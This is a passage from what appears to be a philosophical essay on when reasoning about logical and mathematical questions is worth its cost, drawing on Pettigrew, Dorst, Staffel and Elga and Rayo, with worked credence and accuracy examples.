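| 2 | 3/64 (0.047) | 1/4 | 3/16 (0.188) |
| 3 | 1/32 (0.031) | 1/2 | 1/4 (0.250) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Judged from the start, the first row reduces his expected inaccuracy by 1/256, and each later row reduces it by twice as much as the row before. More than half of the total gain therefore comes from the last row.

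The right-hand column rises for three rows because Jonas starts fairly sure that the formula is not a tautology, and the true rows make him less sure of this. The rise is consistent with the theorem, which also includes the cases where a row comes out false and settles the question.

Partial reasoning can mislead, just as the news that it was dry did. The formula "p or q" is false only in the last row, where both letters are false. If Jonas started with the same credences about it, his credence that it was a tautology would rise from 1/16 to 1/2 over the first three rows. If the bell rang then, his actual inaccuracy would have risen from 1/256 to 1/4, leaving him worse off than if he had never begun.

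### Paying for the reasoning

Reasoning is never free, so Pettigrew adds a cost. If it costs r units of utility to find out which group contains the actual world, a person ought to do the reasoning whenever

Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) u(aᵢ, w) − Σ_w c(w) u(a₀, w) > r.

If the gain is in accuracy, she also needs an exchange rate, which is how much utility she would give up for a given improvement. Suppose Jonas would pay £1 to reduce his inaccuracy by 0.1. The whole truth table is then worth about 59p to him. If each row costs him 10p in time and effort, he will spend at most 40p, so he should draw up the table. He expects to spend only about 19p, because he can stop as soon as a row comes out false.

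But the first row on its own is worth only 4p, so if Jonas applied the condition to one row at a time, he would never start. He has to assess the first row together with what he is likely to do next. Pettigrew makes the same point about inquiry in general with the example of a course of dental treatment. It can be sensible to begin one even though some of the procedures will make things worse, provided that the patient is likely to finish it and would not be much worse off if it were interrupted.

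### Does the theory excuse laziness?

If people are allowed to be unsure of logical truths they have not worked out, someone who never works anything out seems to do nothing wrong. Such a person could be only half confident that it is either raining or not raining. A theory that demands logical omniscience at least counts this person as irrational and gives them a reason to improve.

Hacking answers, and Pettigrew agrees, that the person's mistake is failing to do the reasoning. Many simple logical truths take almost no effort to establish and are useful all the time, so the expected gain far outweighs the effort. Jonas had no such reason to work out p → (q → p) before his teacher asked, because he would hardly ever have used it. His ignorance was therefore not a fault, even though the formula is simple.

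On this view, whether someone is at fault for being unsure of a logical truth depends on how quickly and reliably they can check it. A logic teacher who has derived a law a hundred times can check it in seconds, while a student who learned truth tables last week may need ten minutes and might still get it wrong. If the answer is worth five minutes of either person's time, only the teacher is at fault for remaining unsure. This seems right, and it removes the need to specify how complicated a logical truth must be before anyone may doubt it.

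The answer works less well for "it is raining or it is not". Most people would say that the half-confident person's credence is irrational, but on this theory the credence is fine and his only mistake was failing to think earlier. A defender could say that anyone who understands "or" and "not" has already ruled out the worlds in which the sentence is false. But Jonas understands the arrow in his formula, and the theory is supposed to allow him to be unsure. The theory therefore needs to distinguish knowing a rule from having applied it to a particular sentence. Pettigrew says little about how a person comes to rule out a world, so the theory doesn't specify exactly where that line falls.

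The philosopher Julia Staffel has a related worry about people who have to act before they finish reasoning. Someone who must bet halfway through counting windows has done nothing wrong, but Staffel thinks that someone who must bet halfway through a deduction is more open to criticism, because she already has all the evidence she needs. Pettigrew replies that we criticise her only if we think she had time to finish. If she did, and the bet was worth the effort, the cost condition already implies that she should have finished. If she didn't, having the premises was no help to her. I think this reply fully accounts for Staffel's example, since it is hard to blame Watson for failing to deduce an answer in a few seconds.

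The cost condition also explains why omniscience can look like an ideal. If a reasoner could work out any logical truth instantly and at no cost, the condition would reduce to the original theorem. She would expect to become more accurate by settling any logical question she was unsure of, so she ought to settle them all. This conclusion depends on the accuracy version, because if she cared only about her decisions, she would have to settle only the questions that might change one of them. Observations might still be costly for her, so Pettigrew can require her to know all of logic without requiring her to know all the facts.

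### When credences do not determine the gain

The calculations so far assume that the reasoner has a credence in each world. Real people have credences in some claims but no opinion about most combinations of them. Their credences can therefore fit several sets of weights over the worlds, and whether they should reason can depend on the choice of set.

Suppose a student has a credence of 1/2 in a lemma and 1/2 in a theorem, but has no view on how they are connected. She will win £10 if she says correctly whether the theorem is true, and she could settle the lemma first at a cost of £3. Two of the sets of weights that fit her credences are these:

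| World | Linked | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma true, theorem true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lemma true, theorem false | 0 | 1/4 |
| Lemma false, theorem true | 0 | 1/4 |
| Lemma false, theorem false | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If she guesses now, she expects £5 on either set of weights. On the linked weights, settling the lemma also settles the theorem, so she expects £10 − £3 = £7 and ought to do the work. On the independent weights, settling the lemma gives her no information about the theorem, so she expects £5 − £3 = £2 and ought to guess. Both sets are consistent with Good's theorem, since neither implies that settling the lemma would do harm if it were free. They differ only in how much settling the lemma is worth, which she needs to know to decide whether to pay £3 for it.

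Pettigrew holds that reasoning is mandatory if it comes out best on every set of weights that fits the person's credences. This cautious rule weakens the reply to the laziness objection. The fewer opinions a person has about how claims are connected, the more sets of weights fit, and the harder it is to show that she ought to have reasoned. The student could avoid this by forming a credence about the connection, but with twenty unexamined sentences there are more than a million combinations to consider.

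### Expectations about a proof nobody has tried

Even a student with a credence in every world needs some basis for those credences. Jonas started at 1/16 because he treated sixteen columns as equally likely, but he might equally have thought that teachers usually ask about formulas that turn out to be tautologies. If that had led him to start at 1/2, the table would have been worth 1/4 to him, more than four times what it was worth when he started at 1/16.

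Skyrms shows that the theorem itself does not require a list of the possible results of thinking. He considers someone who simply thinks about a subject and hopes for a flash of insight. She needs only to trust her future opinions, in the sense that her present credence in a claim, on the supposition that she will end up with credence x in it, must be x. Her present credence is then the average of the credences she might end up with, and she never expects to lose by thinking before she decides.

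Trust of this kind shows that thinking has some value, but how much depends on how far she expects her credence to move. Suppose two students each have a credence of 1/2 in a conjecture. One thinks an hour's work has a 20% chance of settling it, the other thinks the chance is 80%, and each would stay at 1/2 if the work failed. Both satisfy Skyrms's condition, but the first expects to reduce her inaccuracy by 0.05 and the second by 0.2. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either estimate. A sensible student would base hers on how often she has solved similar problems, but she would have to judge which problems are similar.

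The same difficulty affects the verdict on Frege. Suppose he was 99% sure that his axioms were consistent, and thought that an afternoon spent on their instances had a one in ten chance of exposing a contradiction if there was one. His chance of finding a contradiction that afternoon would then have been one in a thousand, so the afternoon would have been worth spending only if finding one was worth more than a thousand afternoons. If he had been 90% sure, the threshold would have been a hundred afternoons.

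Someone who is certain of the answer expects to gain no accuracy from checking it. If Jonas had begun with credence 0 that his formula was a tautology, his expected inaccuracy would have been 0, and the cost condition would never have required him to check. Hacking's framework permits that credence, because before Jonas completes the table he has not ruled out the worlds in which the formula is false. So the reply to the laziness objection applies to someone who is half confident that it is raining or not raining, but not to someone who is certain that this is false. A further rule could forbid credence 0 in any world that a person has not ruled out. But someone could obey that rule with a credence of one in a million, and the expected gain in accuracy from checking would then be about one millionth.

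## Does further reasoning always improve expected accuracy?

Oddie's theorem says that a reasoner never expects free information to make her less accurate. Pettigrew sets out the conditions under which it holds for gathering evidence. For a piece of reasoning, they are as follows:

1. The results she might reach form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each world she has not ruled out.
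2. The result she does reach is true.
3. She conditionalizes on that result.
4. The expectation is her own, calculated from the credences she has before she starts.

Jonas's truth table meets these conditions, because each row comes out either true or false and he makes no mistakes. Much other reasoning fails to meet them, because people make mistakes, rely on hunches they can't fully describe, and often don't know what to conclude when they stop without having found anything.

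### Correct steps can make a credence worse

When Jonas draws up the truth table for "p or q", he fills in the first three rows correctly, but each one makes his belief about whether it is a tautology less accurate. His inaccuracy rises from 1/256 to 1/4 over those three rows, then falls to 0 when he completes the fourth.

The theorem allows this because it concerns what Jonas expects before he knows which of the sixteen columns he will get. Suppose he plans to stop after three rows. If he gets the column for "p or q", his inaccuracy will rise by 0.25. If he gets the column for a tautology, it will fall by 0.63, and in each of the other fourteen columns it will fall by 0.004. He therefore expects his inaccuracy to fall by 0.027.

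His teacher knows which column he will get, so she expects him to be less accurate if the bell rings after the third row. They can both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether he should start.

A reasoner can become more confident of the right answer but less accurate overall. In an example from Pettigrew, someone has a credence of 10% in sun, 40% in wind and 50% in rain, and it is actually sunny. When she learns that it is not raining, her credence in sun doubles to 20% and her credence in wind doubles to 80%. Her average inaccuracy over the three claims rises from 0.407 to 0.427. The same thing can happen to a student who correctly eliminates one of three possible answers to an exam question.

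### Computations that can be wrong

Suppose a student has a credence of 0.5 in a theorem, which gives her an expected inaccuracy of 0.25. She can run a computation that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not the theorem is true.

If she treats the verdict as certain, she will end up with a credence of 1 or 0. Her inaccuracy will be 0 if the verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong, so she should expect

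0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

This is worse than not running the computation at all. If she instead conditionalizes on the fact that a 70% reliable computation gave this verdict, her credence will move to 0.7 or 0.3, and she should expect

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

which is an improvement.

If a computation has reliability r, treating its verdict as certain gives an expected inaccuracy of 1 − r, which is below 0.25 only if r is above 75%. Conditionalizing on the verdict instead gives r(1 − r), which is never above 0.25 and equals it only when r is 50%.

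The break-even point rises if the student already has a good idea of the answer. With a credence of 0.9 in the theorem, she expects an inaccuracy of only 0.09, so a verdict she treats as certain has to be more than 91% reliable to help her. Long calculations can easily fall below such thresholds. If each step is 99% reliable and any slip spoils the verdict, a 28-step calculation is right 75.5% of the time and a 29-step one 74.7%.

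These thresholds also depend on measuring inaccuracy by squared differences. Pettigrew describes another acceptable measure, the enhanced log score, on which credence 0 in a truth is infinitely bad. On that measure, the student should never treat a verdict of "false" as certain if there is any chance it is wrong.

The student who treats the verdict as certain breaks the condition that what she learns must be true, because the verdict is wrong three times in ten. If she conditionalizes on the verdict, she learns only that the computation returned "true", which is correct even when the theorem she is checking is false. So the theorem about expected accuracy can apply to unreliable reasoning, provided that the reasoner treats her own result as evidence.

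Further reasoning can fail to improve a reasoner's expected accuracy if she misjudges how reliable it is. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 and believes that a computation is 90% reliable when it is really 70% reliable. She will move to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the result, and expect an inaccuracy of 0.09, measured by squared error. Her true average inaccuracy will be 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if she had stayed at 0.5.

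### Mistakes in a proof

Staffel also objects that Hacking's approach gives the wrong verdict when someone makes an obvious logical error. Pettigrew discusses her objection using Jonas's original formula, p → (q → p). Jonas carelessly writes "false" in the second row and becomes certain that the formula is false there. Under the theory, he should conditionalize on this, and if he does, he seems to have met every requirement of rationality. Staffel accepts that a person should conditionalize on a false observation, but not on a logical falsehood.

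Pettigrew replies that the problem arose when Jonas became certain, and that Jonas responds correctly to that certainty. He compares Jonas to someone who becomes certain that a green hat is yellow because of a brief fault in her vision. Given that certainty, she should revise her other credences to match, and doing so will spread the error.

This seems right, but the theory then needs an account of when a person may become certain of a result. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew mentions one possibility, on which a person rules out a world if a reliable process excludes it. But a reliable process can still occasionally exclude the actual world, as Jonas's method of truth tables just did.

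The 70% example suggests that Jonas should treat what he wrote as evidence about the row. Also, if he becomes certain that the row is false, no later check can change his mind, because conditionalizing never raises a credence from 0. Suppose instead that he allows for a slip in one row out of twenty. He starts with a credence of 0.5 that the second row is true, and writing "false" lowers it to 0.05. If he checks again and gets "true", he returns to 0.5, and a second "true" raises his credence to 0.95.

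This also helps with a puzzle, which Elise Woodard has discussed, about why someone who already knows the answer to a question should double-check it. Pettigrew points out that a second check is further evidence, though usually weaker, because its result tends to agree with the first. If the student runs a second computation that is also 70% reliable and whose errors are independent of the first, her expected inaccuracy falls from 0.21 to 0.18, a smaller gain than from the first run. If the second run would repeat every error of the first, she gains nothing. Pettigrew adds that people also double-check to recover confidence they have lost. Direct experience might justify a credence of 99%, while a memory of it three days later justifies only 90%. The same could be true of a proof that someone remembers working through last week.

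### Results that overlap

Reasoning can also mislead when every result is true but the possible results overlap. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre, and its owner will answer a question about its colour truthfully. He will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre.

Someone who starts with a credence of 1/3 in teal, asks, and conditionalizes on the answer will always end up at 1/2, because either answer leaves open teal and one other colour. Her expected inaccuracy about teal is 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22 before she asks, but her inaccuracy afterwards is certain to be 0.25. If she is offered a bet that wins 3 units on teal and loses 2 on any other colour, she will refuse it now, because her present credences give it an expected loss of a third of a unit, but she will accept it after either answer.

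She could avoid this by thinking about why the owner said what he did. He says "teal or ochre" only if the handkerchief is ochre, so his answer should make her certain that it is ochre. Miriam Schoenfield proved the general result in 2017. A reasoner who conditionalizes on having received a piece of evidence, rather than on the evidence itself, never expects to become less accurate, even if the evidence is false or overlaps with other evidence she might have received.

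Philosophers disagree about whether people can always follow Schoenfield's policy. In an example from Timothy Williamson, a clock has one hand and no numbers. The hand points to one of twelve hours, and an observer can only see its position to within an hour. If it points to 2, her evidence is that it points to 1, 2 or 3. If she could tell that this was exactly her evidence, she could infer that the hand points to 2. But in the example, she can't see well enough to know exactly what her evidence is.

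If she conditionalizes on the evidence itself, she becomes more accurate about the hour. But she also becomes two-thirds confident in the wrong answer about whether the hour is odd or even, so her inaccuracy on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The same could happen in mental arithmetic if a student's feel for a sum ruled out every total except the right one and its two neighbours. It would mislead her about whether the total was odd.

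Bernhard Salow concludes from such cases that evidence of this kind is impossible, and Dmitri Gallow proposes a different rule for revising credences. Pettigrew thinks that the evidence is possible and that the observer should conditionalize on it if she gets it, but that she should not look at the clock if she only cares whether the hour is odd or even. An advantage of his view is that it treats a foreseeable bias as a reason not to inquire, though this is no use to someone who has already looked.

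### Which overlaps do no harm?

The theorem still holds for some overlapping results. In 1989, the economist John Geanakoplos gave three conditions, which Pettigrew restates, that are together sufficient. First, the evidence must be true. Second, in any world the person's evidence leaves open, the evidence she would have must rule out everything her actual evidence rules out. Third, if two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one must contain the other.

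Suppose a student's search for a proof succeeds if the theorem is true and teaches her nothing if it is false. If the search succeeds, she can rule out every world in which the theorem is false. If it fails, she rules out no worlds, not even those in which it would have succeeded. The sets of worlds left open in the two cases overlap, but they meet the conditions that Geanakoplos gave. If her credence in the theorem starts at 0.5, it will move to 1 if the theorem is true and stay at 0.5 if it is false, so her expected inaccuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

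This student is odd, because she should know that a failed search means the theorem is false. The example makes sense only if she can't tell that her search has taught her nothing.

The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein found a more general test in 2023, building on work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues on the value of evidence for decisions. A reasoner trusts her later credences if, for any claim and any number t, her present credence in the claim is at least t on the supposition that her later credence in it will be at least t. Levinstein proved that she is guaranteed not to expect a loss of accuracy, on any measure in a broad class, if and only if she trusts her later credences in this way. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is stricter, because it requires the two credences to match exactly.

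The person asking about the handkerchief fails the test because her credence in teal is 1/3 now and she knows it will later be 1/2. The student who treats a 70% reliable verdict as certain also fails, because her present credence in the theorem, conditional on her ending up with credence 1 in it, is only 0.7.

### An experiment on searching one's memory

Reasoners often can't tell what a failed search has taught them. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) studies this with word puzzles. A person sees a string of letters with some blanks and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. If she thinks of one, she knows the answer is yes, but if she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed an obvious word. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it, and he counts searching one's knowledge for a proof as the same kind of case.

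Suppose half the strings can be completed to form a word, and people find a word in half of those cases. On the standard account, someone who finds no word learns only that she hasn't found one, and her credence that there is one should fall to 1/3. Dorst suggests that she may also respond to hints in the letters that she can't identify with certainty. In his simplified model, the string looks like a word exactly when a word fits. If she has missed a word, her credence should rise to 2/3, although she can't be sure that this is the right response.

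| Case | Chance | Credence in a word, standard account | Credence in a word, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On the standard account, her average later credence is 1/2, the same as her starting credence. On Dorst's account, it is 7/12, or about 58%, so before she has seen any letters she can expect her credence to rise. The search still lowers her expected inaccuracy, from 0.25 to 0.17 on the standard account and to 0.08 on Dorst's.

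A critic may say that if someone can respond differently when she has overlooked a word and when there is no word to find, she can tell the two cases apart and should be certain which she is in. Dorst replies that this assumes anyone who can distinguish two situations at all can distinguish them with certainty. His reply is plausible, because people's hunches do seem to be better than chance and still uncertain. But it is less clear that someone can be at fault for ignoring a hint when she can't tell which hint she has received.

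Dorst tested whether searches like this shift people's opinions in a predictable direction. Participants judged how likely it was that each of four fair coins had landed heads. One group, which he calls Headsers, saw a string with a solution if the coin had landed heads and a string without one if it had landed tails. For the other group, the Tailsers, this was reversed. After the word puzzles, the average credence in heads was 57.7% among Headsers and 36.3% among Tailsers.

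Finding a word is also stronger evidence than not finding one, and people may respond too little to weak evidence. To check this, Dorst showed other participants a marble instead of a string. One urn held a black and a red marble, the other held two red ones, and the coin determined which urn the marble came from. A black marble proves that the urn is the mixed one, and a red marble should lower a person's credence in the mixed urn to 1/3. On the standard account, this matches the word puzzle, but with marbles there is no doubt about how to respond. The credences of Headsers and Tailsers who saw marbles diverged much less. The gap between the groups was 7 to 23 percentage points larger with words than with marbles (95% confidence interval).

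The experiment is good evidence that failed searches can bias people in a predictable direction, and that weak evidence alone doesn't explain the bias. It doesn't show whether the participants were rational, because people who failed to find a word might have mistakenly lowered their credences too little, which could have produced the same averages. Dorst also notes that the result shows only that he could predict the shift, not that the participants could.

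### Many good searches can add up badly

A small bias matters more over many searches. Suppose Haley, a Headser in Dorst's paper, faces a long series of word puzzles, each tied to its own coin. She starts 50% confident that more than half of the coins will land heads. If each search raises her average credence in heads to about 58%, she will end up nearly certain that more than half landed heads, and she can predict this at the start.

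If she were certain to finish with a credence of 0.9 that more than half landed heads, then by her starting credences she should expect an inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if she never began.

This seems impossible if each search improves her expected accuracy. Dorst proves that it is impossible if she should welcome each step whatever question she might be asked. His series therefore uses a weaker condition, that each step be expected to improve her accuracy only about the questions she should care about, such as how the coins landed. Between searches, she forgets the letters but keeps her credences about the coins. She then has no hints left to wonder about, so she settles on the credence she has, and the next search looks worthwhile again. At the start she wants to do one search but not the whole series, and after each search she wants to do one more.

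People forget the details of their reasoning, and remembering everything would be a heavy demand on a bounded reasoner. This counts against rejecting the weaker condition on the grounds that forgetting the letters is the mistake. A mathematician might try to prove fifty conjectures and remember only how plausible each one seemed when she gave up. If she finds it easier to recognise a proof than to recognise that there is none, she may believe too many of the conjectures. If she kept notes on her failed attempts, she would avoid the forgetting on which this version of Dorst's argument depends.

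### Stopping halfway

A reasoner who is interrupted must decide which credences to act on. Suppose the bell rings when Jonas has completed two true rows, and he has to bet on whether his formula is a tautology. His credence has risen from 1/16 to 1/4. Pettigrew says he should use 1/4, provided each step was worth taking. Each row meets the theorem's conditions, so even by his starting credences, Jonas would rather bet with the results of two rows than with none.

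Staffel accepts this answer for interrupted observations but not for interrupted deductions. In *Unfinished business*, Staffel (2025) distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people have towards possible answers while they are still reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which they reach when they conclude. She also distinguishes being rational for the time being from being rational overall. One of her examples of unfinished reasoning is the search for a mathematical proof.

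The distinction fits Jonas's case, since his 1/4 is only a stage on the way to an answer. It also explains why one might want to criticise a credence without blaming the person for having it at that moment. But if Jonas has to bet now, he needs some number, and going back to 1/16 would mean ignoring two rows of correct work.

Interruptions are harder to deal with when the steps don't individually satisfy the theorem. Pettigrew imagines a headscarf that is equally likely to be red, rose, peach or orange, and an observer who can look at it under two lights. Under the first light, a red or rose scarf leaves her with the possibilities red, rose and peach, while a peach or orange scarf leaves her with rose, peach and orange. As with the clock, she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. Whatever the colour, her credence in "rose or peach" rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The second light would rule out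 one more colour and return her credence to 1/2.

Suppose she looks under the first light and must then immediately accept or refuse a bet that wins £4 if the scarf is rose or peach and loses £6 otherwise. The bet loses £1 on average by her starting credences but gains 67p by her new ones. If she accepts, she takes a bet that the first light has wrongly made attractive, as she could have predicted, but if she refuses, she ignores true evidence.

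Pettigrew objects to the natural answer that people should always use all their evidence, because Hosiasson proved her theorem to explain why this is a good rule, and the theorem doesn't apply here. He admits he has no satisfactory solution. A reasoner can reduce the problem by choosing steps that are each worth taking even if she has to stop right afterwards, like Jonas's rows.

### Better credences and worse decisions

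Accuracy and good decisions usually go together, but either can improve without the other. Pettigrew shows that evidence can be false in every possible case and still lead to better choices. Suppose an engineer thinks that a lorry weighs 8, 9, 11 or 12 tonnes, with equal credence in each, and a bridge can carry 10 tonnes. Her calculation always swaps 8 with 9 and 11 with 12. If she trusts it, she will always be certain of the wrong weight but make the right decision about the bridge.

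The opposite can happen to people who avoid risk more than expected utility theory allows. The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953, using a lottery with a hundred tickets. For a logical version, take two remote digits of π, which form a number from 00 to 99, and suppose that someone thinks each number equally likely. She faces one of two choices:

| | 00–88 | 89 | 90–99 |
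|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice: B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice: C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Second choice: D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer A to B because A is guaranteed to make them rich, and D to C because they will probably get nothing either way and D has the larger prize. Suppose someone with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 88. If it isn't, the options in each choice are equally good. If it is, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D, so she should make the same decision in both choices. If she would then take the chance at £5m, the calculation could move her from A to B in the first choice. If she would take the certain £1m, it could move her from D to C in the second. She would therefore pay to avoid the calculation in one of the two choices, even though it would make her more accurate about the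 number.

On Lara Buchak's theory, such preferences are rational, and refusing free information can therefore be rational too. An opponent can treat this as a reason to reject the theory. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue that the problem extends to accuracy, because someone who avoids risk in Buchak's way may also want to avoid the risk of becoming less accurate.

A similar problem affects people whose credences fit several sets of weights. Suppose a student has a credence of 1/2 in a lemma and 1/2 in a theorem. Her credences fit one set of weights on which the two are either both true or both false, and another on which exactly one is true. She is offered a bet that wins £6 if the theorem is true and loses £4 if it is false. The bet gains £1 on average under both sets, so she accepts. If she first settles the lemma, one set will make the theorem certain and the other will rule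 it out. Γ-maximin, one rule for such cases, selects the option with the best worst-case expectation. Under this rule she will now refuse the bet, whichever way the lemma turned out, because its worst-case expectation is a £4 loss. By her present credences, settling the lemma first therefore reduces her expected gain from £1 to zero.

Other people's reactions can also make reasoning harmful. Suppose a buyer could check the figures in a contract in her head, and it is worth £300 to her to know whether they are right. If the seller notices that she is checking, he will raise his price by £500. If she expects him to notice, she should not check, even though checking would make her more accurate. Working out the answer to a logical question may well change what other people do, even though it doesn't change the answer.

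Here the buyer can count the £500 as a cost of reasoning. The answer is less clear when someone has already predicted what the reasoner will do. In a puzzle devised by William Newcomb, a person may take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing £1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put £1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is a program, and she could work out its prediction from its code.

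Under evidential decision theory, she should judge each act by what she should expect given that she performs it. She should therefore take only the closed box, for an expected £990,000. But if she first works out what is in it, she will take both boxes, because doing so will be worth £1,000 more whatever she finds. The program will very probably have predicted this, leaving her with an expected £11,000. So under evidential decision theory she should not work out what is in the box, even if doing so is free. Under causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about, she should take both boxes in any case, so working it out does her no harm. In 2024, Michael Nielsen proved that, among theories that evaluate an act by supposing that one performs it, a theory never counts free information as harmful if and only if it belongs to a certain family of causal decision theories.

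## How should a reasoner choose what to work out next?

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a reasoner usually expects to gain something by working out an answer. But she can't work out every answer, so she has to compare the value of different pieces of reasoning before she has done any of them. Elga and Rayo represent a single state of mind with several sets of credences, and they use this representation to model how she might make the comparison one thought at a time.

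### Credences that depend on attention

Two people doing a crossword need a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. One writes it in, while the other leaves the squares blank. They have the same information, but only one of them can recall it while looking at the puzzle.

Elga and Rayo describe a person's state of mind with a table. Each row pairs a condition he might be in when he makes a choice with the credences he would act on in that condition. The second solver acts on a high credence that D-R-E-A-M-T spells an English word when he is working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, and on a low one when he is working on it without "dreamt" in mind. In any condition, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility by the credences in that row. If the credences were the same in every row, this would be the standard rule.

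What a person is attending to also determines which logical facts she can use. Someone who understands "and" must be certain that "it is sunny and windy" is true exactly when both parts are, but only while she is attending to both parts. The model avoids the argument about chains of obvious steps because a competent reasoner respects each step in some row of her table, but no single row has to include them all.

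The credences in each row obey the axioms of probability but can still give a contradiction a credence above zero, because the model includes worlds where words like "and" work differently, and a sentence that is in fact contradictory is true in some of them. One objection is that the model treats logical ignorance as ignorance about language, whereas Frege was wrong about mathematics. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief is a pattern of dispositions across the whole table, including dispositions to say and infer things, so Frege's mistake need not appear as a credence in any one row. The dispute matters little for choosing what to think about, because if Watson has to bet on a sentence, he needs to know whether it is true, however philosophers describe his uncertainty.

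### Watson takes a bet apart

In another of their examples, Moriarty sends an associate to offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

Here S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", and &, ∨, and ¬ mean "and", "or", and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson at first considers only the whole sentence, not its parts, so he may think it could well be true. Suppose his credence is 0.2. The bet costs £5 and would then have an expected return of £20, so he will buy it if he decides immediately.

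Instead, he thinks it over. Whenever he attends to some parts of the sentence, he learns how the connectives apply to them and conditionalizes every row of his table on what he has learned, so he keeps each result when his attention moves on. Elga and Rayo spell out the first two steps below, and the rest follow the same pattern.

| Watson attends to | He can now use the fact that |
|---|---|
| S, ¬W | "S & ¬W" is true exactly when both parts are |
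| S & ¬W, S | "(S & ¬W) ∨ S" is true exactly when S is |
| S, W | "S & W" and "W & S" are true exactly when S and W both are |
| W & S | "¬(W & S)" is true exactly when S and W are not both true |
| S & W, W | "(S & W) ∨ W" is true exactly when W is |
| the remaining conjunctions | the whole sentence requires S, W, and that they are not both true |

At the end, Watson has credence 0 in the sentence in every row, and he declines the bet.

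Elga and Rayo judge whether Watson was right to think it over by treating attending to something as an option like any other. If Watson finishes the analysis, he will buy the bet only if the sentence turns out to be true, so the analysis has an expected value of 0.2 × £95 = £19, before counting the effort. Buying straight away has an expected value of £15. The analysis is therefore worth doing if the effort costs him less than £4. The £4 difference is his 0.8 credence that the sentence is false times the £5 he would lose by betting on it. The £100 prize adds nothing to the value of thinking, because he would also win it by buying at once.

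Halfway through analysing the sentence, Watson could look at a part he has not yet examined, return to one he has already analysed, or think about a childhood memory. If he thinks that an unexamined part is very likely to give him a new insight and the other options are not, he should choose the unexamined part, provided he cares enough about the money. Elga and Rayo conclude that if he keeps choosing this way, he will eventually discover the contradiction.

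That conclusion depends on how Watson values a single step. He learns only how "S & ¬W" works from the first step, which may leave his credence in the whole sentence close to 0.2. He would refuse the bet only if that credence fell below 0.05, so the step may be worth nothing on its own. In that case, his only reason to take it is that it makes later steps useful.

### Counting windows or working out a street

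The same approach applies when a reasoner has to choose between questions. In Pettigrew's version of the window case, Jane, the counter, is bidding for a lucrative contract to replace the windows. She has counted 2,000 and knows there are at most 10,000. She considers the 8,000 remaining totals equally likely.

Jane then overhears that Madison Avenue runs north-east to south-west. She once noticed on a map that Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she could work out which way Park Avenue runs. Until she does, she assigns credence 1/4 to each of four directions. Finishing the count and working out the direction would both rule out possible worlds, so Pettigrew can compare them in the same terms.

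Finishing the count isn't necessarily the better choice just because it would settle a question with 2,000 times as many open answers. Even if Jane cared only about accuracy, the better choice would depend on how she combined her inaccuracies about the separate answers. Adding them up favors the count, which would reduce her expected inaccuracy by nearly 1, compared with 0.75 for the inference. Averaging them for each question favors the inference, which would reduce it by 0.19, compared with about 0.0001 for the count.

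Jane can choose by comparing the stakes. Suppose the exact count would raise her chance of winning a $100,000 contract by 20 percentage points. Finishing the count is then worth $20,000 to her. She has no plans that depend on the direction of Park Avenue, so working that out is worth perhaps a dollar.

The same comparison applies to the stranger who may be having a stroke. The question of whether he needs an ambulance has only two possible answers, fewer than the question about the street. But suppose that nobody else will help him, that Jane would know what to do after a moment's thought, and that she values getting him help in time at $1 million. Then she should stop counting and think about him even if she believes there is only a 3% chance that he needs an ambulance, because thinking about it is worth 3% of $1 million, or $30,000.

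A more sophisticated method than counting open answers is to measure information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. This accounts for some answers being more likely than others, but it still ignores the stakes. Suppose a student faces two yes-or-no exam questions and has time to settle only one beforehand. She is 50% confident in her answer to the first, and a mistake would cost her £1. She is 90% confident in her answer to the second, and a mistake would cost her £100. Settling the first gives her one bit of information and settling the second only 0.47, but the first saves her an expected 50p and the second £10.

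Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, uses a pair of questions with this structure to prove that a reasoner who always chooses the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. But if there is a maximum loss, a computation that provides very little information can't be worth much. Information measures value exactly in one special case, where the final task is to state credences and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the credence in the true answer.

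Costs and stakes can also change during an inquiry. Pettigrew describes a detective going through 24 hours of CCTV footage because she thinks DNA testing would be expensive. If she learns that the testing is cheap, she should switch to it, even though she had good reason to start with the footage.

### The value of a computation

Pettigrew points out that decision theory can evaluate a selection that nobody makes consciously, including one made by an algorithm. Russell and Wefald had already applied decision theory to programs. In their theory, a program should run the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a positive value.

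Write b for the program's present beliefs and U(b) for the expected utility of the act that looks best given those beliefs. If the program runs computation c and then acts, its beliefs will have changed to b′, which it can't predict with certainty. The value of the computation is then

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c),

where E stands for the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This is the same comparison that Pettigrew makes for reasoning that has a cost.

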